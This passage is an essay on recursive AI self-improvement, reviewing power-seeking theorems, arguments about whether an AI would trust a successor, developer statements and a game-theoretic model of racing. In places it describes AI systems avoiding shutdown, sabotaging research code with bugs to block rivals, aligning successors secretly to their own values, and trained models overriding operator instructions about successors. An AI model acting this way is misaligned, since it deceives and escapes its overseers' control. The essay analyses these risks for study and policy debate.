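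(*E* − *c*) × *m* > *E*

With 100 units and a cost of 20, *m* has to be more than 1.25. The table shows how other circumstances change the answer for improvements that cost 20 units each.

| Effort available | What the improvement offers | Yield without it | Yield with it | Improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5-fold gain | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| 100 | 1.2-fold gain | 100 | 96 | No |
| 1,000 | 1.2-fold gain | 1,000 | 1,176 | Yes |
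| 100 | Even chance of a 1.5-fold gain or none | 100 | 100 on average | Makes no difference |
| 100 | 1.5-fold gain, but the goal is fully met at 90 | 90 | 90 | No reason to bother |
| 100 | 1.5-fold gain, but the agent counts breaking a rule against it as a loss of 30 | 100 | 90 | No |

An agent's reason to improve itself depends heavily on how much work it has ahead. An agent with 1,000 units of effort gains from any improvement of more than about 2%, so Omohundro's robot, with an endless series of games to play, has a reason to make even tiny improvements. An agent with a short job has much less reason to improve itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own cognition would only delay the milk.

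Gallow also distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, in the row with the even chance, the agent would benefit from having the extra ability but has no reason to try for it.

A limited goal usually weakens the case for improvement, but there are exceptions. If the goal were fully met at 110 instead of 90, the agent could reach it only by improving itself. A request for a proof beyond the AI's present ability is a goal of this kind. Bostrom adds that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on using resources indefinitely, because it could always check its count again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if the checks have no downside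 for it and it has nothing else to do. An agent that also cared about finishing quickly or using few resources would stop.

The example assumes that the agent plans ahead. A system that responds only to its immediate situation has no reason to make a change that only helps it later, and Gallow notes that an intelligent system might perform tasks without wanting anything. The agent must also be able to change itself. Today's language models can't retrain their own weights without the laboratory's chips, so most of the improvements they could make on their own are fairly small. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the improved system would have different goals.

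Whether an agent would keep improving itself after the first round depends on how much effort each further round takes. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between improving itself and pursuing its goals, and each improvement makes its remaining effort 1.5 times as productive. If every improvement takes 20 units, the first raises its total yield from 100 to 120 and the second to 135, but the third adds nothing, so the agent stops after two. If each improvement also speeds up the work of self-improvement, the second takes only about 13 units and the third about 9. The yield then rises to 120, 150 and 195, and all the rounds together never take more than 60 units, so every further round is worthwhile. This assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. An agent's reason to continue therefore depends partly on the returns to self-improvement, which also determine whether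 there would be an intelligence explosion.

### What the theorems prove

The worked example uses a goal that is easy to quantify. Several researchers have tried to prove a more general result about most of the goals an agent could have.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards. They defined the power of a state *s* roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing:

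POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the highest total reward available from *s*, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down for good stays in a single state, which has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

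In their theorems, "most goals" means most of the ways to shuffle any given set of rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and settle permanently in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in only six of them. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, it should carry on in the other 18. More generally, if one option leads to a set of futures that contains a relabelled copy of the other option's futures, the first option is best under at least as many shuffles as the second. Under most reward functions, a Pac-Man player should therefore avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

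These results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. To apply them to self-improvement, we would have to show that the improved agent could reach futures like all those it could have reached before, and others as well. The agents in the theorems also already choose the best possible policy, so they can't get better at choosing. Such a model can include self-improvement only as access to new actions or states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the results to a wide range of decision-making methods, including many that are not optimal.

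Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by a different method. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, so that she is no more likely to favour one possible world than another. In any one-off choice between two acts, such as improving herself or not, she is then equally likely to prefer either.

But a one-off choice leaves out the main benefit of self-improvement, which is that the agent can later do things it couldn't do before. Suppose Sia has four plans, and three of them begin with self-improvement. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but the best of the four begins with self-improvement three times out of four. In his own analysis of longer decisions, Gallow similarly finds that Sia tends to favour choices that allow her more choices later, so random desires should favour self-improvement if it opens up more plans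 than it closes off.

Gallow warns against reading too much into this. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survives. The same tendency leads her to play. He also finds a tendency to favour acts that leave less to chance, which may count against self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what she would choose after an upgrade. And a tendency to favour one option over another doesn't make that option likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

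Tarsney (2025) partly defends the older idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In his model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

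Tarsney includes cognitive self-improvement when it helps an agent get more information from its evidence. If this takes no time or other resources, it can't leave the agent with fewer options, because the agent could always ignore what it learned. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

Real self-improvement takes effort, though. The agent in the worked example uses up 20 units of effort, so it loses some options and gains others. Tarsney accepts that most choices, if not all, involve trade-offs like this. He proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, and argues that convergence is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. That condition resembles Bostrom's special case. The theoretical support is therefore weakest for the kind of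 AI that would start the loop, a roughly human-level system whose first improvements might be modest and take a lot of effort.

Arguments for convergence assume that some actions "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a more basic doubt about whether existing accounts of promotion can support the alarming conclusions. When a goal comes in units, promoting it can simply mean getting more of them. It is less obvious how greater ability would promote a goal like keeping a promise.

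### From possible goals to trained systems

Nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes it a central objection that goals aren't chosen by shuffling. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make him prefer a crime, such as robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. It doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values.

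Thorstad also questions whether counting states is a good way to predict behaviour. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a vast network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. By the same counting method, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. But a sensible agent would presumably see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. If so, the fact that shutdown is only one state is not a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

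Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim than the one considered here, namely that AIs would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Those values wouldn't stop anyone from learning accounting, however. Similarly, a well-behaved AI could have as good a reason to improve itself as a ruthless one when doing so harms nobody and breaks no rules.

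One of Thorstad's objections even supports the idea that friendliness makes little difference. He points out that Turner and colleagues define power as an ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity would seek it too. Thorstad takes this as a reason to doubt that the theorems establish any danger, but Yudkowsky had made the same claim about self-enhancement in 2001.

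To consider what goals training would produce, Thorstad reviews cases in which AI systems learned something their designers didn't intend. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that these systems were very simple and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

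The answer is decent evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weaker evidence of how it would act over a long task in which nobody stops to ask whether each step is acceptable. None of these cases required the system to decide whether to improve itself. A more direct test would resemble the worked example. Researchers could give a model a long task, let it spend part of its time improving its own tools or instructions, and vary how long the improvements take and how much they help. If the model improved itself only when the benefit was worth the time, and did so for both charitable and trivial tasks, the result would support Omohundro's prediction for that model. If it improved itself only when told to, the result would cast doubt on his prediction.

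Training could also lead an AI to improve itself without giving it an open-ended goal. Developers reinforce whatever leads to good results. On long tasks, that may include building a better tool before starting the work, while on short ones it would favour starting right away. A model could learn both habits and still have no goals beyond its current task. It wouldn't need any further goals to build a better successor if its developers gave it that task.

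## Would an AI hold back because it could not trust its successor?

An agent's goals might not survive its own improvement, although the worked example in the previous section assumed they would. An AI that builds a more capable system is in much the same position as the people who built the first one, because it has to make something cleverer than itself want what it wants. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and an AI that couldn't solve it might do better not to improve itself.

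This objection starts from premises that people who expect self-improvement already accept, which makes it harder to dismiss than most. Omohundro thought an AI would protect its goals for the same reason it would improve itself. If building a successor puts those goals at risk, the two drives conflict, and his argument doesn't establish which would be stronger.

### How much risk is worth taking?

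In the example, an agent with 100 units of effort spends 20 of them on an improvement and gets a yield of 120 from the rest. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the improved system pursues other goals, and that its work is then worth nothing to the original agent. The expected yield is 120 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 100 only if *p* is below one sixth. In general, the agent should improve itself only if

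(*E* − *c*) × *m* × (1 − *p*) > *E*

The acceptable risk depends heavily on what the agent stands to gain and what happens if it waits.

| Circumstances | Yield from holding back | Yield if the successor keeps the goals | Improve only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100 | 120 | 1/6 (17%) |
| The improvement makes the agent ten times as able | 100 | 800 | 7/8 (88%) |
| A successor with other goals also does damage worth 100 | 100 | 120 | 1/11 (9%) |
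| If the agent waits, there is an even chance that a rival leaves it with nothing | 50 on average | 120 | 7/12 (58%) |

An agent whose goal has no upper limit would therefore accept a tenfold improvement at an 80% risk, even if it had refused a modest one at a 20% risk.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each round of improvement multiplies the yield by 1.2 but carries a 5% risk that the system loses its goals. Each round then multiplies the expected yield by 1.14, so each is worth taking. After ten rounds the expected yield is 3.7 times the original, but the chance that the system still has its original goals is only 60%. An agent that judges the risk correctly at every step can still easily end up with a descendant that has different goals.

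### Gans's paperclip maker

The economist Joshua Gans turned the objection into a formal model. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and asks whether it would take over the world's resources to do so. His argument has four steps:

1. Agents live in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything that a weaker agent owns.
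2. The AI starts with no power, but can spend resources to acquire some. If each increase in power brings in more than it costs, the AI carries on until it owns everything.
3. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power.
4. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want its resources. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips instead of some, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

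The result depends on the third step, which is an assumption. Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of fetching resources for paperclips. He replies that the specialist could never be certain it had fetched enough, so it might keep accumulating power just in case. But if an AI could reprogram itself and still commit its later self to its original goals, it would not need a separate specialist, and the takeover in the second step would again be possible. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this.

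Even if we grant the assumption, the model does little to rule out RSI. The paperclip AI still switches on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. Nothing in the model stops those AIs from switching on better researchers. Gans describes an AI that improves its technology but refuses to build anything that could take its resources. This might be good news for people, but it requires research ability to be separable from power, which seems doubtful. An AI that was very good at computer security research, for example, would presumably know how to take over other people's computers.

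### Salib's broader version

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, tries to do without Gans's assumptions. He argues that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for people, whatever method the AI uses.

He starts with a paperclip AI that builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI takes apart the hardware its maker runs on, because that contains steel too. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the first AI's goal is to maximise the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal will try to maximise *its* own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal.

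The first AI could instead link both systems to a single score, so that they succeed or fail together. Salib replies that a trained system may not care about its score. Training rewards whatever behaviour goes along with a good score, and the system may come to value the behaviour itself, like the agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. An AI rewarded in training for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same score, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The successor would then score better, but the first AI would consider the metal it used for casting wasted.

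The first AI can't simply copy its love of bending into a successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that neither it nor anyone else can read. Rewriting itself is no safer than building a separate system. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that a system whose goals had drifted would want to keep the new ones.

An AI would hold back only if it recognized the risk in improving itself. Salib therefore asks in what order three abilities would appear: improving itself, recognizing that risk, and aligning a successor.

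| Order of appearance | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself at first, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without a pause |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor |
| See the risk, align, improve | Solves alignment first and improves itself once it can |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

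Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that a better system could have different goals. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because few of the ways to build a capable system also give it the right goals. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could explain why one AI might endanger another but was not much good at AI research.

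If aligning a successor were easier than improving AI, self-improvement could start without a pause. Salib replies that this would be excellent news, because people could then align AI too.

He predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly the human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". This condition makes the prediction hard to test, because for now the companies that develop AI decide what to build.

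Salib's ordering is partly persuasive. An AI that could design its own successor would very probably understand that the successor might not share its goals. But he treats alignment as either solved or unsolved. In the worked example, an AI that was 90% confident in its successor would accept the original 20% gain, which suggests that a partial solution could be enough. Recognizing a risk also doesn't always stop someone from taking it. Many of the people building advanced AI have publicly warned that it could cause human extinction. Salib attributes their continuing anyway partly to competition, which AIs might also face.

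### Could an AI prove that its successor is safe?

An AI could avoid the gamble entirely by changing itself only when it had proof that the change was good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

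A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its environment, and a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The search program looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the search program.

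If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites. A proof that one rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that the machine would do worse to wait for another. It can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standards of the old one. In an environment that rewards one simple action repeated forever, it might delete its search program, rather like Bostrom's sea squirt.

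This caution makes the machine reject even good changes if it can't prove they are improvements. Nobody knows how to prove that a retrained neural network will behave well in the world, so a strict Gödel machine built as a neural network would hardly ever retrain itself.

A more basic difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. An AI can't work out in advance everything that a cleverer successor will do, since it would then be just as clever itself. It has to trust the way the successor reasons. Suppose that both of them use the same formal theory, *T*, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". To trust the successor, the first AI would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, or □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out:

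If *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, the theory can show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement. If it could show this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. An AI of this kind therefore can't give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation would have to use a weaker theory than the last, and self-improvement needs the opposite.

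Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposed two that do not.

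The obstacle may matter less for an agent that deals in probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch some first results. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change it, given the chance. They show that certain idealised agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, provided that their rewards depend on what they do and not on how they think. One of the proofs, though, more or less assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". The results also concern an agent with no reason to change, so they don't yet explain how an agent could trust a much more capable successor.

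The obstacle keeps an AI from being certain that it can trust its successor, but people rarely have certainty either when they hand over a company or a laboratory. In the original example, an agent needs to be only five-sixths sure. Recent systems that modify themselves have also given up on proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, approximates Schmidhuber's design with a coding agent that edits its own code and chooses changes by estimating how much further improvement they will lead to. Because this is an estimate of ability, a change could score well on it while altering what the agent tries to do.

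### Losing goals by degrees

An AI might also lose its goals without ever taking a risk that looked large. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the ability to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, because the agent judges each change by its present goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked what happens if the agent is slightly less than perfectly rational.

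Their agent can gain up to one unit of value at each step, and it discounts later steps by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. Its choices are always within a small amount, ε, of the best available. But a loss that occurs *t* − 1 steps later looks smaller by a factor of γ^(*t*−1) when the agent makes its choice. An error that is worth no more than ε now can therefore cost as much as

ε / γ^(*t*−1)

when the time comes, up to everything that the agent could still have achieved.

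With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent can achieve at most 10 units. If it tolerates errors of 0.1 units, or 1% of that maximum, the possible loss grows to about 8% of the maximum after 20 steps and to all 10 units after 44. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can lose everything sooner.

By contrast, an agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting may do badly, but it doesn't get worse over time, because it never makes a change it considers harmful. Unfortunately, any real system would presumably also choose imperfectly.

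Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, assuming that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They don't claim that a typical agent would decay this fast, but their result suggests a gap in Salib's argument. He expects an AI to hold back because it sees a threat to its goals, but an AI that discounts the future could see the threat and consider it too distant to matter.

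Goals might also change because the AI learns more. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines a friendly AI programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that souls don't exist. Other goals might also turn out to rest on mistaken ideas about the world. Tegmark adds that people understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce, but use contraceptives anyway. An AI couldn't avoid this problem just by refusing to build a successor, since its goals could also change whenever it learned something important about the world.

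### Ways around the problem

Some improvements don't change an AI's goals. The simplest is to run more copies, which have the same weights. Salib objects that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways no member intended. Another such improvement is faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe, but notes that an AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He also suspects that a mind running thousands of times faster might develop different priorities.

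A third kind of improvement, which Salib doesn't discuss, may matter more. An AI could find a way to run its existing weights with less computing power, or write itself better tools. If it halved the computing power each copy needed, the same chips could run twice as many copies, which could look for further efficiency gains. This software feedback loop doesn't require the AI to train a successor. The gains would probably run out before long, since there must be some minimum amount of computing power needed to run a given set of weights, but they could take an AI some way past the point where Salib expects progress to level off.

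Competition is another reason not to wait. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it can rationally accept a successor that is more likely than not to have different goals (see the table of risks). Salib thinks AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can, because there might be only a few of them, they could show each other their code, and identical copies could predict each other's choices. But he acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, and that for a neural network this requires the same breakthrough in reading weights that would help align a successor.

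Salib also suggests that such AIs might corrupt data or add bugs to research code to stop people from building better systems, partly because developers tend to retire old models when they have new ones. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon gains little by holding back, and might prefer a successor that probably shares its goals to one that its developers design without it.

An AI might misjudge the risk, as people often do with their own projects. Or it might not care what goals its successor has, because its only goal is to finish its current task. If some AIs hold back and others don't, the others will build the successors, so a few reckless systems could matter more than many cautious ones.

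Finally, an AI might find a way to make a successor it could trust. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI made of unreadable weights could design a much more comprehensible kind of AI that can understand and edit itself. Nobody knows how to do this. In the meantime, an AI could compare a successor's choices with its own in millions of test cases, but it would face the same difficulty people have with AI, which is that a successor clever enough to recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

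### What models do when asked to design a successor

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a language model could influence the development of its successor. Models without special training left the successor to the operator in charge of them in 96% of cases, and made it a continuation of themselves in the other 4%. Versions trained to identify with their goal, their preferences or their family of models made the successor their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases, against the operator's instruction. Most of the time they also gave it their own conception of themselves.

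The test measured whose successor it would be, and every response in the figures for the untrained models involved having one, so it doesn't directly show whether a model would hold back. It still bears on Salib's argument, because the trained versions, like the AIs he has in mind, have something of their own to preserve. About half the time, they tried to preserve it by shaping the successor. They may have underestimated how hard that is, and a questionnaire gave them little reason to think about it.

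*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar question among its 4,174 about AI safety. A model must choose between designing a successor that adopts its developers' goals and designing one that is secretly loyal to the model's own values. The question comes from a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 has to work out how to align Agent-5 to itself.

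The researchers trained several fairly small models from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. On the questions based on articles and similar sources, a model with ordinary training data chose the bad option 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the data consisted of extra documents in which AIs behaved well, and rose to 51% with extra documents in which they behaved badly. These rates cover many topics, not just successors, and neither answer to the successor question allowed the model to decline the job. Still, they suggest that a model's choice about its successor could depend more on its training data than on any calculation of risk.

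A test of Salib's claim would need to offer the model a third choice, keeping the current system, and vary the chance that the successor would turn out differently. His prediction would have some support if models became less willing to build a successor as that chance rose, even when their instructions didn't mention the danger.

### Would a friendly AI be more careful?

An AI is most likely to hold back if it has lasting goals of its own, plans far ahead, expects only a modest improvement and has no rival close behind. The first human-level AI might meet many of these conditions. Its early improvements could be small, and it would know no better than its developers how to align something more capable. It is less clear that it would have lasting goals.

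A friendly AI would face the same technical problem, since its friendliness would be encoded in unreadable weights like any other goal. It would also have more to lose, because people might suffer or die if it built the wrong successor, while a paperclip AI's mistake would mean fewer paperclips. A friendly AI should therefore demand much better odds, as in the row of the table where a bad successor does damage.

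A friendly AI's position is easier in other ways. An AI that wants people to do well has no reason to mind whether it or another system helps them, so it would not see its copies as competitors or its own retirement as a loss. It could also ask its developers for help, since they want the successor to be friendly too. They could test the new system, compare it with the old one and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An unfriendly AI that was hiding its goals would have to align its successor in secret, perhaps while pretending to align it to something else.

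However, friendliness doesn't always favour waiting. A friendly AI that could cure diseases sooner with a more capable successor would see harm in every month of delay, and it might hurry if it thought that someone else was about to build an unfriendly system. But a friendly AI of the kind Yudkowsky described should differ from an unfriendly one by letting people decide whether to gamble with their future.

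## Would the loop start even if no AI wanted it?

An AI can help build a successor without caring whether there is one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could with the resources it had. From that one general prompt, the AI trained a small model from scratch without further help. When he asked for a better one, it tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. The result was far weaker than the AI that built it, so this wasn't self-improvement. But the AI did the work because a person asked it to, and laboratories can make the same request with far more computing power.

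Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to improve itself. Self-improvement could also happen "regardless of friendliness" when people run the loop, because the AI would be doing the work for their reasons and would not need its own.

Economists' models of the loop treat AI in this way. In general form, they make the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, depend on three things:

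d*A*/d*t* = *F*(*L*, *C*, *A*)

*L* is the combined research labour of people and AIs, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. *A* also appears on the right because past progress affects how hard the next idea is to find. No term represents what the AI wants. Two models that do equally good research add the same amount to *L*, even if one cares about human welfare and the other about paperclips.

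Values can still matter. An AI that refused to work would reduce *L*, and a government that restricted the use of chips would reduce *C*. But if the AI does the work and the developers keep supplying chips, the loop can run without the AI having any goal of its own.

### What the developers say they intend

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use "RSI" to mean only fully autonomous self-improvement. They write that Anthropic has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its models. They think the evidence points to a future in which AI does most of the work while people still choose research directions and judge the results. They also describe a more extreme future in which AI systems build their successors and people mostly check what they do. Clark, a co-founder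 of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

That is more a forecast than a plan, but OpenAI has stated its intentions more directly. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company is focusing its research on RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but he gives this lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. ABC News (2026) reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

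Pachocki also writes that he is not recommending greatly accelerating AI research as the right collective choice, especially in the short term. OpenAI has similarly denied that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Elon Musk sounded more enthusiastic in March 2026, when he said of his company's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop".

Some start-ups exist mainly to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI). Conitzer lists Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive describes its staff on its website as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". The Japanese company Sakana AI has set up an RSI Lab, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

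### What they say about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but it remained unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

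David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.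 It argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less because it would mostly change who leads.

### Conitzer's game

A developer that expects a process to be harmful might still start it because it thinks a rival will. Conitzer examines this with a game in which two developers each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other, but it also causes some expected damage, which both suffer equally.

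Suppose first that the damages add up, so that two starts do twice as much damage to each developer as one. A developer that starts gains 1 and suffers the extra damage from its own start, whatever its rival does, so it is better off starting if one start does less than 1 in damage. If both start, each ends up with 1 minus twice that damage. Both would then have been better off if neither had started, provided the damage from one start exceeds 1/2.

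| Damage from one start | Do damages add up? | Each developer's payoff if both start | Payoffs if only one starts (starter, other) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | Both start and both lose |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | Neither starts |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

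If neither starts, both get zero. A damage of 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma: each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither started. If damages add together, a damage of 3/2 removes the dilemma, because a developer then does worse by starting, even if its rival has already started.

However, a second developer starting RSI might add no danger, because RSI might either destroy humanity or do no harm, whoever started it. In that case, a developer that expects its rival to start will suffer any damage anyway, so it might as well collect the benefit. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should hold back too. Conitzer compares this coordination game to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour lights them, the other can't protect the house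 by holding back.

Whether a developer should start depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to start. Suppose the damage is 3/2 whether one developer starts or both do. Starting then yields −1/2 whatever the rival does, while holding back yields −3/2 if the rival starts and zero if it doesn't. The developer should therefore start if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. If the damage were 10, that chance would have to exceed 90%. Developers that fear a catastrophe should find it easier to trust each other, provided they fear it equally.

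Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes. If the first start does damage of 3/2, a second developer gains by following if its own start adds less than 1 to the damage, which is two-thirds of what the first start did. If the first start does damage of 3/4 and a second start adds no further damage, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, because both developers can start and still come out 1/4 ahead.

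In the coordination game, an agreement that meets Anthropic's condition of verifiable restraint could be enough, because a developer that can see its rival has stopped has no reason to start. In the prisoner's dilemma, that developer would still gain by starting, so the agreement would also need penalties.

The game assumes that both developers agree about the damage, but real developers may not. A developer that expects a damage of 1/4 will start, whatever its rival thinks. If the rival expects 3/2 and believes that damages don't accumulate, it has a reason to follow. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is optimistic enough to start. Conitzer also admits that nobody may face a single decision to press a "button", since laboratories can automate research gradually. He suggests that developers could create a clearer decision by agreeing on a red line.

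### How an AI's values could still matter

An AI's friendliness affects the game by changing how much damage developers expect. Developers who trust their model expect less damage and are more willing to start the loop. A model that only seemed friendly would have the same effect.

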